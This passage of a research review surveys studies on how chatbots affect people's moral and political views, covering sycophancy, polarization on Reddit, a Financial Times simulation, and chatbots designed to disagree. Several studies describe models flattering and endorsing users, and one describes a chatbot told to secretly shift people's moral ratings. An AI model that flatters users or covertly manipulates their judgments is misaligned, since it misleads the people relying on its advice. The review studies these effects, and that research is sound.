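Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when it was labeled as written by an AI, but it affected their judgment just as much. The effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is evidence that people do not correct for flattery the way the sophisticated users in the formal model do.

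The main weakness of the experiments is that every participant received advice. In the live conversations, the averages work out to about 5.2 for people whose chatbot endorsed them and 4.2 for people whose chatbot disapproved. Disapproval would account for most of that gap if people who consulted nobody would have averaged 5, but endorsement would account for all of it if they would have averaged 4.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison.

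The researchers also heard only one side of the real quarrels, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement. In the imagined quarrels, at least, the forum's readers had agreed that the person was at fault.

### Choices about money, risk and fairness

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing group. They had 1,510 Americans make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists use to study behavior. In one, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Any amount sent is doubled but has a 10 percent chance of being lost. Other decisions involve choosing investments, estimating a tax bill or dividing a prize between a winner and a loser.

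Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending a substantial amount or sending little or nothing. For some decisions they then made their final choice immediately, and for others they first talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot's instructions imitated those of an ordinary consumer product, and in one of the two chatbot conditions it was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Everyone experienced all three conditions, in random order.

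The researchers defined polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned up (toward sending more, say) and people who had leaned down. The chatbot's effect on polarization is then

$$\Delta = \beta_{\text{up}} - \beta_{\text{down}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{up}}$ is the change that the conversation caused in the first group's choices and $\beta_{\text{down}}$ is the change it caused in the second group's. A positive $\Delta$ means that the chatbot pushed the groups apart. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with having no conversation.

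| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that favored the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Change among people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap between them ($\Delta$) | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks, and gave more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leaning. The two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a conversation, and the chatbot closed roughly a fifth of that gap. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect.

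Conlon and Schwardmann described their tasks to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and few expected these results. Although 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart, only six experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would draw choices together and that sycophancy would work against this.

The effect appeared in more than one kind of decision. The estimate was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks, and at least marginally significant in ten. The only task in which the chatbot seemed to polarize people was deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the measure. When the researchers used people's confidence in each option instead of their choice for three yes-or-no decisions, the overall estimate fell from about 0.21 to 0.13.

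Eight tasks involved moral or social concerns, and the chatbot made choices more similar in these about as much as in the others. The eight included sending money to a stranger, setting a price for a carbon offset, and judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. In such tasks people weigh their own interests against those of others, or one public good against another. Few people have built their lives around the answers, as some have around opposition to abortion or assisted dying.

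Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. More than a third of its arguments opposed the user's leaning, and people have probably thought less about the reasons against their own leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. They also became more certain that their final choice was right for them, including in tasks with no correct answer, so they don't seem to have changed their choices out of confusion.

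Convergence was lower in tasks where the chatbot gave more one-sided arguments. The balance of arguments predicted the result better than flattery did. Rathje and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about facts and validation, with a different subject and different methods.

### How the results fit together

The teams tested different chatbots on different subjects, and compared them with different alternatives.

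| | Chatbot | Outcome | Subject | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate, told to question, or given no special instructions | Attitudes and certainty | Four political issues | A conversation about pets |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorses users about as often as commercial models, or disapproves | Belief in being right, willingness to repair | Quarrels | Endorsement against disapproval |
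| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Final choices | 30 decisions, many with real money | No conversation |

Much of the conflict between these results disappears when the same comparison is made across experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their ordinary one did, so extra agreement pushed people toward their starting positions in all three sets of experiments. An ordinary chatbot did not significantly harden people's views or choices in either of the two sets that compared it with no relevant conversation.

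Cheng and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they compared endorsement only with disapproval. An ordinary chatbot might leave someone in a quarrel surer of being right than a critical friend would, but no surer than if they had thought about it alone. The relevant comparison depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If they would have called a sister who tells them the truth, the relevant comparison is with the critical friend.

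The remaining difference is that a chatbot told to agree made people more extreme about politics than a conversation about pets did, but did not push people's economic decisions apart compared with no conversation. The most likely explanation is that people already knew more about the political issues. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot can add little except further support for one side. Few have thought about how much to save when next season's income is uncertain, so even a biased adviser may mention something new. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot had a larger effect in making choices similar among people who had at first misunderstood the task, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

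Political opinions also reflect who a person is, which investment decisions rarely do. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when identity or pride is at stake. But the danger may not be limited to politics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Batista and Griffiths found that using AI may increase confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks, in a classic nonpolitical reasoning task from 1960.

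The kind of outcome probably matters too. Moving a slider from 80 to 83 has no consequences for the participant, and may express loyalty more than a changed belief. Most of the economic decisions involved real payments, so people had a reason to listen to advice that could make them money. Willingness to apologize falls somewhere in between. On a survey it is only a stated intention, but the messages that Cheng and colleagues collected suggest that the change would show up in what people wrote to each other.

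Assisted dying has features of both kinds of subject. A campaigner who has argued about it for years is like Rathje's participants, and one-sided facts could harden her view. Someone who first thinks about it when a parent falls ill is more like a person facing an unfamiliar economic decision, and might learn a good deal from a chatbot that mostly agrees with him. Neither experiment shows how agreeable chatbots affect people with firm convictions and little information, a common combination in moral disputes.

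### Whether people want to be flattered

If users prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have a reason to build them. Cheng and colleagues think this is already happening. Their participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones and were about 13 percent more willing to return to the same adviser. Companies train models on users' reactions, so such ratings could make the next model even more sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues' participants also preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, and picked them when given the choice.

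Conlon and Schwardmann found that the preference has a limit. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that the researchers would carry out a few of these choices. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower than the ordinary one for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, and people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The quality of the underlying model mattered more, as people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want another conversation with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o.

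These findings are consistent if people like agreement only up to a point. The other two teams compared a chatbot that took the participant's side with one that did not, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Existing products may already be close to what users like best.

To look for a trend across the market, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy. They calculate that even if the slight upward drift were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic version in the experiment. The comparison doesn't include models released since May 2026, and a company could change how its models behave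 much faster than the past trend would predict.

People also wanted the chatbot mainly for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer. They were less interested in using it for moral tasks, where it would polarize them most. Those who used AI at least weekly in their own lives converged more than those who used it less. These results are reassuring about people who use AI to make decisions, but less informative about people who go to it for comfort after a fight with a spouse.

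Someone can dislike flattery and still prefer an adviser who shares their views. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) comes close to testing this. Each of 1,000 participants spent three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is a good investment for humanity, with a chatbot based on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot an opinion for or against and an extroverted or introverted personality, so it agreed with some participants by chance and did not adapt its opinion to please them.

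Participants rated chatbots that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. A shared personality made little difference, though introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less.

A chatbot fitted to a user's values would have this advantage from the first message, without flattery. The user might trust it more for the same reason the believer in the Paleo diet trusts his friends. People could get much of the effect without personalization by choosing among ready-made chatbots with different outlooks. But Eder and colleagues measured impressions after one short discussion. People who depend on a chatbot for months may come to care more about whether its advice works.

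### Moral judgments after two weeks

Most of these experiments measured people within minutes of the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) questioned participants again after about two weeks. Their final sample was 53 young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, and 47 of them completed the follow-up.

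Each participant rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). These included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each case, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half the rounds, they discussed the case, and the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's judgment, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other rounds, they discussed something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

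| Conversation | Rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate changes are convincing, because ratings barely moved after the neutral conversations. The chatbot that argued for strictness had the larger effect, though only about half the participants had given any case a rating low enough to trigger it.

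The evidence that the changes last is weaker. Ratings near the end of a scale tend to drift toward the middle when people give them again, even if no one has persuaded them. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found that high ratings after neutral conversations had also fallen two weeks later, so some of the lasting change may have happened without the chatbot. The ratings right after the conversation and those two weeks later did not differ significantly, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time.

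The new judgments did not reliably carry over to participants' ratings of how much punishment each person deserved. Overall, the chatbot's effect on these ratings was small at first and undetectable after two weeks. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like the persuader.

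Unlike a flattering chatbot, this one pushed against participants' leanings. It made harsh judges milder and mild judges harsher, so their judgments became more alike. The experiment did not test a chatbot that pushed people further in their own direction, though its effects might last as long. The experiment does show that moral judgments about minor cases are easier to change than one might expect, at least when a chatbot has been told which way to push.

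### From agreement to fitted values

None of these five teams gave people a chatbot fitted to a profile of their values, which is more general than a single opinion or behavior. The sycophantic chatbots supported whatever position or behavior a participant brought to the conversation, and Eder and colleagues' chatbot shared or opposed one opinion.

Suppose a Catholic woman is inclined to help her father get an assisted death. A chatbot fitted to her religious values would give her reasons against it, unlike a sycophantic one, and its effect on her might resemble that of the persuasive chatbot in Hong Kong. If she already opposed assisted dying, both chatbots would agree with her, and Rathje and colleagues' results would be the better guide. Whether the fitted chatbot hardened her view would then depend on whether it also told her the facts that favor the other side.

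The experiments were also short. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the convergence faded over ten decisions, but most people finished all ten in about an hour. Over months, small changes could add up, or people could learn to ignore praise they hear every day. The chatbot would also change as it learned about them. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made several models more lenient toward their users, so a chatbot may become more sycophantic over many conversations.

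Four of the teams measured only what people thought or chose. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring moral exchange by asking whether participants would go back to the person they had quarreled with. A direct test of personalized value alignment would randomly assign people to a chatbot with their own value profile, a standard chatbot or no chatbot. After several months, the researchers would ask each person what opposing arguments they had heard, whether they could state those arguments fairly, and how often they still discussed moral questions with someone who disagreed.

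## What standard chatbots do to opinion at scale

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that isn't personalized to their values. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports that OpenAI has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. With that many users, even a slight push on opinion in one direction could matter, and critics of personalization have to compare its effects with those of standard chatbots.

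Two attempts to measure the effect seem to conflict. In a *Financial Times* test, chatbots drew people toward the political center, but in a study of Reddit, political comments moved apart after ChatGPT came out.

### Simulated voters and four chatbots

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch argues that chatbots moderate opinion. In his account, the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, whereas radio and television favored elites and experts because few could afford to broadcast. He expects chatbots to resemble radio and television because "their underlying dynamics push them towards objective reality" (quoted in the blog From Arse to Elbow, 2026). Kotran makes a commercial version of the argument, that AI companies' most important customers are businesses, which need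 accurate answers, while social media rewards engagement.

Burn-Murdoch tested the idea with tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and social beliefs. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the source as the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the test, describes the procedure in UnHerd (2026). Language models played the part of users, and half of them had instructions to hold beliefs taken from the survey. They discussed political subjects with each of the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated where a person would end up, $x'$, by averaging the user's first opinion, $x$, with the chatbot's response, $m$:

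$$x' = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,m$$

All the chatbots drew people away from the most extreme positions. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled toward the center-left, and Grok pulled toward the center-right. To see how both can be moderating, suppose people place themselves between 1 (far left) and 10 (far right), one chatbot always answers 4.5, and Grok always answers 6.5. (The numbers are invented.)

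| User's first opinion | After the center-left chatbot | After Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

Grok moves the person in the middle to the right but the hardline conservative to the left. With either chatbot, the distance between the two hardliners shrinks from 7 points to 5.6.

The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. Burn-Murdoch found that these beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

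### What the averaging assumes

Rosen-Birch is right to object to the 20 percent weight. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of persuasion in the journal *Science*, but the models in that study were told to persuade people, so its results do not show that everyone who talks to a chatbot moves a fifth of the way toward its position. The figure also leads to absurd results over time. If two people kept getting the same answer from a chatbot and each moved a fifth of the way toward it every time, ten conversations would remove about 89 percent of the gap between them.

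But the weight affects only the size of the shift. With any positive weight, people move toward the center as long as the chatbot's answer is less extreme than their own view. Burn-Murdoch did test whether the answers were less extreme, and the result is a real finding about chatbots. For the same reason, the use of simulated users matters less than Rosen-Birch suggests. By his own account, the calculation used each simulated user's starting opinion and never relied on that opinion changing.

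He is wrong to say that Burn-Murdoch completely ignored sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held after an adjustment for sycophancy, even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. This is compatible with audits such as the one by Bisbee and colleagues, in which chatbots tailored their answers to the user. Suppose the center-left chatbot answers 7 instead of 4.5 when it talks to the conservative at 9. The formula still moves him to 8.6, closer to the center.

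The formula also assumes that people move toward a chatbot's position. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In its experiment with voters, ordinary information-seeking conversations moved people up to 5 percentage points toward the chatbot's view. But people respond to more than a chatbot's position. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people became more extreme after a chatbot agreed with them and gave them one-sided facts. An average could produce that result only if the chatbot's position was more extreme than the user's.

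Averages can also hide extreme answers. Rosen-Birch doubts that "center-right" suits Grok, which once called itself "MechaHitler". Aldahoul and colleagues found that models which look moderate overall often give extreme answers on particular topics, and these cancel out when averaged. A chatbot that was far left on immigration and far right on taxes could count as centrist while pushing its users toward extremes on both issues.

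The *Financial Times* test is therefore decent evidence about the positions chatbots take and very weak evidence about how far they move people.

### Political comments before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users of r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers scored the slant of each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that Democrats in Congress favored in 2021, such as "gun violence," or that Republicans favored, such as "gas prices." They then classed each user as liberal, neutral or conservative based on the user's average score from June through November 2021.

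OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Political talk may change between fall and winter in any year, so a simple comparison of the months before and after the release could mislead. Wang and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in average slant, $S$, from the fall of 2022 to the following winter, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

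$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{winter 22–23}} - S_{\text{fall 22}}) - (S_{\text{winter 21–22}} - S_{\text{fall 21}})$$

The effect was −0.0030 for liberal authors and +0.0026 for conservative ones, so the two sides appeared to move apart. Each shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But most comments contain no partisan phrases and score 0, so a small shift can change a comment's rank considerably. Wang and colleagues calculate that shifts of this size would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side.

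Wang and colleagues also checked whether something other than ChatGPT could explain the result. Americans had voted in midterm elections three weeks before its release, and Reddit might have been growing more polarized for years. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier. If the elections or a long trend were responsible, the sides should also have moved apart after these false dates. They did not move apart after any of them, and after the two earliest they seemed to move toward each other.

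### The year without ChatGPT

A difference between two changes can come from either one. Adding the coefficients that Wang and colleagues report gives the change in each year separately.

| Measure and authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
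| Hostility, liberal authors | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative authors | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |

Slant barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and conservative authors moved very slightly to the left. Almost all of the estimated polarization comes from the previous year, before ChatGPT existed, when both sides drifted toward the center. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier pattern, not an absolute divergence. Attributing the polarization to ChatGPT requires assuming that both sides would have drifted toward the center again without it.

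The way the researchers classified authors offers a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. Suppose a woman wrote three comments in the fall of 2021, and one complained about gas prices. That comment gets her classified as conservative and also counts toward the conservative average for that fall. In the winter she writes about something else and scores 0, so she appears to have moved to the center. A year later, her fall and winter comments both come after the period used to classify her, so no such drift appears.

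The estimated effects are largest for people who comment rarely and people with extreme scores, the two groups for whom chance should matter most. Less active authors shifted about four times as much as active ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, because these authors' comments became longer and more predictable relative to the year before, and machine-written text tends to be both. But the relative increase in length also comes from a drop in the earlier year. Among less active liberals, comments became 3.2 words shorter in the winter before ChatGPT and 0.2 words shorter in the winter after its release.

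The false dates do not rule out regression to the mean either, since it would produce a drift toward the center. A better test would classify authors by comments they wrote before September 2021 and exclude those comments from the comparison.

The measure of slant is also weak. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven machine-learning classifiers, and none explained more than about 0.1 percent of the variation in its scores. Someone who attacks "voter ID laws" gets a conservative score just for naming them. The study therefore does not establish that ChatGPT polarized the forum.

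### Calmer comments and echoed posts

The drop in hostility is more credible because it happened the year ChatGPT was released. It is small, at 3 to 4 percent of a standard deviation on a measure of how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate". A separate measure of toxicity also fell, but that drop was only borderline statistically significant.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused the drop in hostility. An election campaign ended in the fall of 2022, and people may have calmed down after the vote. The tests with false dates that Wang and colleagues describe concern slant, so they do not address this possibility. Hostility also fell more among active authors, who showed the fewest signs of using ChatGPT, and it fell in comments that looked entirely human. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted comments made the forum more polite and that other people adapted. But a cause unrelated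 to ChatGPT could produce the same pattern.

Calmer language also does not necessarily mean less affective polarization. Conservative authors' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. They became slightly gentler with both groups, so we can infer little from this about how much they disliked liberals.

Wang and colleagues attribute the supposed polarization to how AI-assisted comments respond to posts. After ChatGPT's release, comments that looked AI-assisted shifted from their author's usual slant toward that of the post. A liberal's comments became more liberal in reply to another liberal and less liberal in reply to a conservative. They argue that the shift in replies to like-minded users was larger and drove the sides apart.

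This could happen even if the original explanation for the year-to-year change is wrong. Xu, Fan and colleagues found in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) that four models' replies to social media posts were less emotional than the posts but close to them in meaning. Someone who pastes a post into ChatGPT and asks for a reply might therefore get a calm one that repeats much of the post.

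Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they used detection software and counted the 30 percent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. That is a high share for a product in its first three months, though they report similar results with cutoffs of 10 and 50 percent. Long, careful comments by people could easily end up in this group, and such comments are also more likely to repeat phrases from the post. This repetition would register as agreement in the phrase count even if the commenter was arguing against the post.

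With these corrections, the Reddit study and the *Financial Times* test no longer conflict much. Burn-Murdoch measured chatbots' positions, while Wang and colleagues measured public writing, which they warn is not the same as belief. A person could hold milder opinions after using a chatbot and still ask it to draft a partisan comment. Neither study shows that standard chatbots have changed what the public believes. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people follow little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce at scale.

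### Dilemmas that divide people

Chatbots also give people reasons, and shared default values could narrow the range of those reasons without changing anyone's position. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares models' moral judgments and reasons with those of people. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum of personal quarrels that Cheng and colleagues also used. In one, a parent of two can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school and asks whether it is all right to refuse. Some readers think family comes first, while others think the parent owes more to the children.

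The dataset includes 51,776 judgments by the forum's readers, each with a verdict and a reason. Models may have been trained on the forum's posts, and they tend to side with whoever tells the story. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never recognized as coming from the forum.

They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They measured the gap between the share of people who found the behavior acceptable, $P_{\text{human}}$, and the share of a model's answers that did:

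$$\Delta = |P_{\text{human}} - P_{\text{model}}|$$

If 55 percent of readers accepted the parent's refusal and a model accepted it in 90 percent of its answers, the gap would be 0.35.

The average gap between the models' judgments and people's was 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Anthropic's. Models came close to people's judgments when at least 90 percent of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, and even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time. Pooling answers from all ten models reduced the average gap only slightly, to 0.22. A person who consults several companies' chatbots may therefore hear less disagreement than they would from a few dozen strangers.

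When millions of people take a divisive question to the same model and get the same verdict, that verdict can become the usual advice even if only half of them would accept it. The same consistency is not a fault in an aunt with firm opinions, because she advises only one family and other families have their own advisers.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 types and counted how often each appeared.

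| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models neglected less common values, such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare. In the example of the brother's tuition, two people can reach the same verdict for reasons that would make them disagree about the next case. This difference is harder to see when the set of reasons is narrow.

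In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models also lean the same way when values conflict. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had them choose between two options. One person, for instance, was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. In every forum, all three models tended to favor exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection. A standard chatbot could therefore encourage many people to leave home without taking a political position.

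The direction of this lean may depend on the test. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found it harder to make models express power and achievement than caring, which suggests the defaults favor caring in some settings. Both datasets come from English-language forums, and Russo and colleagues expect theirs to reflect mainly Western norms. The users of one forum don't represent humanity well, but they still disagreed more, and for more reasons, than the models did.

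### The same answer and fewer reasons

A shared default gives people a common reference point but also a narrower set of reasons. It helps most with facts, because opponents can argue from the same ones. The best evidence for this benefit is Burn-Murdoch's finding about conspiracy theories, which does not depend on his assumption about how far people's views would shift.

On divisive moral questions, the benefit is smaller and the harm is greater. Suppose a chatbot relies on autonomy as heavily when it discusses assisted dying as it did in the everyday dilemmas. A supporter and an opponent would both learn to discuss the subject in terms of personal choice. They could argue about the same answer, but the opponent might never find words for her worry about how assisted dying would affect families or the medical profession. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited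 yet*, warns that a consensus produced by AI could bring a new kind of groupthink. If the consensus formed this way, opponents would have less to learn from each other.

People also can't use a shared reference point unless they know they share it. Newspaper readers know that others have read the same article, but a chatbot's answers are private and can vary with the user and the company. If conservatives mostly used Grok and liberals mostly used ChatGPT, each side would have its own default.

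Personalization would not necessarily restore the missing reasons, because the supporter of assisted dying would see the opponent's worry only if his own model's answers included it. If the shared default covered a wider range of reasons, both of them would see that worry.

Russo and colleagues tried to do this with Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimated how often people appeal to each value. They then drew many small value profiles at random in those proportions and had the model judge the dilemma once with each profile. None of the profiles belonged to the user. The average gap between the model's judgments and people's was 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the pool of ten models. For the most divisive dilemmas, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The ten most common values made up 51.3 percent of mentions instead of 81.6 percent. On 300 new dilemmas, the improvement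 was smaller, with the gap falling from 0.24 to 0.11.

A user who asks once would still get only one of these judgments, so the researchers also made a version that combines several profiles in a single answer, following the idea of Overton pluralism. They showed 100 people answers to five dilemmas each. Participants rated the combined answers as more pluralistic than ordinary ones and about as clear and useful, and preferred them in 51.6 percent of comparisons. This very slight preference suggests that a company could include more sides of an argument in its default answers without driving users away.

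## Chatbots built to voice disagreement

Russo and colleagues' combined answers present several moral views together, but a chatbot can also argue for a view its user rejects. Since late 2024, researchers have tested this with several thousand Americans, mostly on political issues. Their experiments help show whether an assistant that has information about a person's values can still present other moral reasons.

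### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

People expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin et al., 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot breaks this expectation. In the study, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about and wrote down their position. Each person then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot playing a Republican who also opposed them.

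The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, an ally who agreed. Affective polarization is again the gap in warmth toward the two parties, in degrees. Participants gave the other two ratings on five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Satisfaction with the talk | Willingness to talk politics with that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagreed | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
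| Opponent who agreed | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The agreeing opponent mainly made people warmer toward the other party, while the disagreeing ally mainly made them cooler toward their own. The effect of the disagreeing opponent disappeared when Kim and colleagues analyzed only the participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. None of the conversations measurably changed how extreme people's positions were.

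At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, which the researchers presented as unrelated. The effects on affective polarization had disappeared, but people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view than people who had met an agreeing ally did.

All three chatbots satisfied people less than the agreeing ally did. Disagreement reduced satisfaction much more than the other party's label did, since an opposing-party chatbot that agreed was only slightly less satisfying than the agreeing ally. The last column is harder to interpret because the question was about whichever party the chatbot represented, and most people would rather talk politics with their own side anyway.

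The agreeing opponent improved people's feelings the most but gave them no reasons against their position. The disagreeing opponent improved their feelings less, but the messages participants wrote to it scored highest for quality of discussion, mostly because participants developed their points and responded to what the chatbot had written. A company that judged its chatbot only by its effect on affective polarization could therefore choose a design that adds nothing to the exchange of moral reasons.

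### Five minutes with a typical opponent

A simulated opponent would help moral discourse more if it made people more willing to talk to a real one. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested this in one of the five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which had 3,960 participants in total. In that study, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chatted for five minutes, either about immigration with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party or about cats and dogs with an ordinary chatbot. Participants then chose between spending three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and spending them contemplating their own death, and had to do whichever they chose.

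Of those who had met the simulated opponent, 67 percent chose the real conversation, compared with 61 percent of the others. The difference is small, but it reflects what people did, unlike most outcomes in experiments on agreeable chatbots. It shows that more people were willing to start a conversation, but not whether they listened.

In another of the studies, 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat. Those who talked to a simulated Republican about environmental policy felt 9.75 degrees warmer toward Republicans than those who talked about pets. A week later the difference was about 1 degree and no longer statistically significant. When the researchers combined this study with an earlier one, they found a small lasting effect, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

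### Arguing and listening

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, varied the chatbot's manner instead of its party. In two experiments, 1,035 American adults talked to GPT-4o-mini. Most discussed whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on: Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns or energy. One chatbot argued against them bluntly, while another did so while acknowledging their views, hedging its claims and asking questions. A control group talked about firefighters.

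The table gives the effects of the listening chatbot in standard deviations, combining both experiments.

| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion on the issue | 0.27 | No significant difference |
| Warmer feelings toward people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Willingness to talk to the same chatbot again | Not compared | 1.35 |
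| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | Not compared | 0.29 |

Counterarguments made people's opinions less extreme however the chatbot delivered them, but people became warmer toward those who disagreed only when the chatbot listened well. The results for willingness are less clear, because the blunt chatbot may have put people off. Participants wrote more receptively to the listening chatbot, but this didn't carry over when they later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel measured everything on the same day, so they cannot tell how long the effects lasted.

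It also matters who supplies the opposing arguments. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot taking the other side or alone in an essay. Right after the conversation, affective polarization fell more among people who had defended their own view against a chatbot than among people who had argued against their own view. People who argued against their own view with a chatbot also understood the other side less well than people who had written that case alone, probably because the chatbot was giving them arguments for what they already believed. The essay groups had only 58 people in total, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing out an opponent's case may sometimes help people understand the other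 side better than debating a chatbot does.

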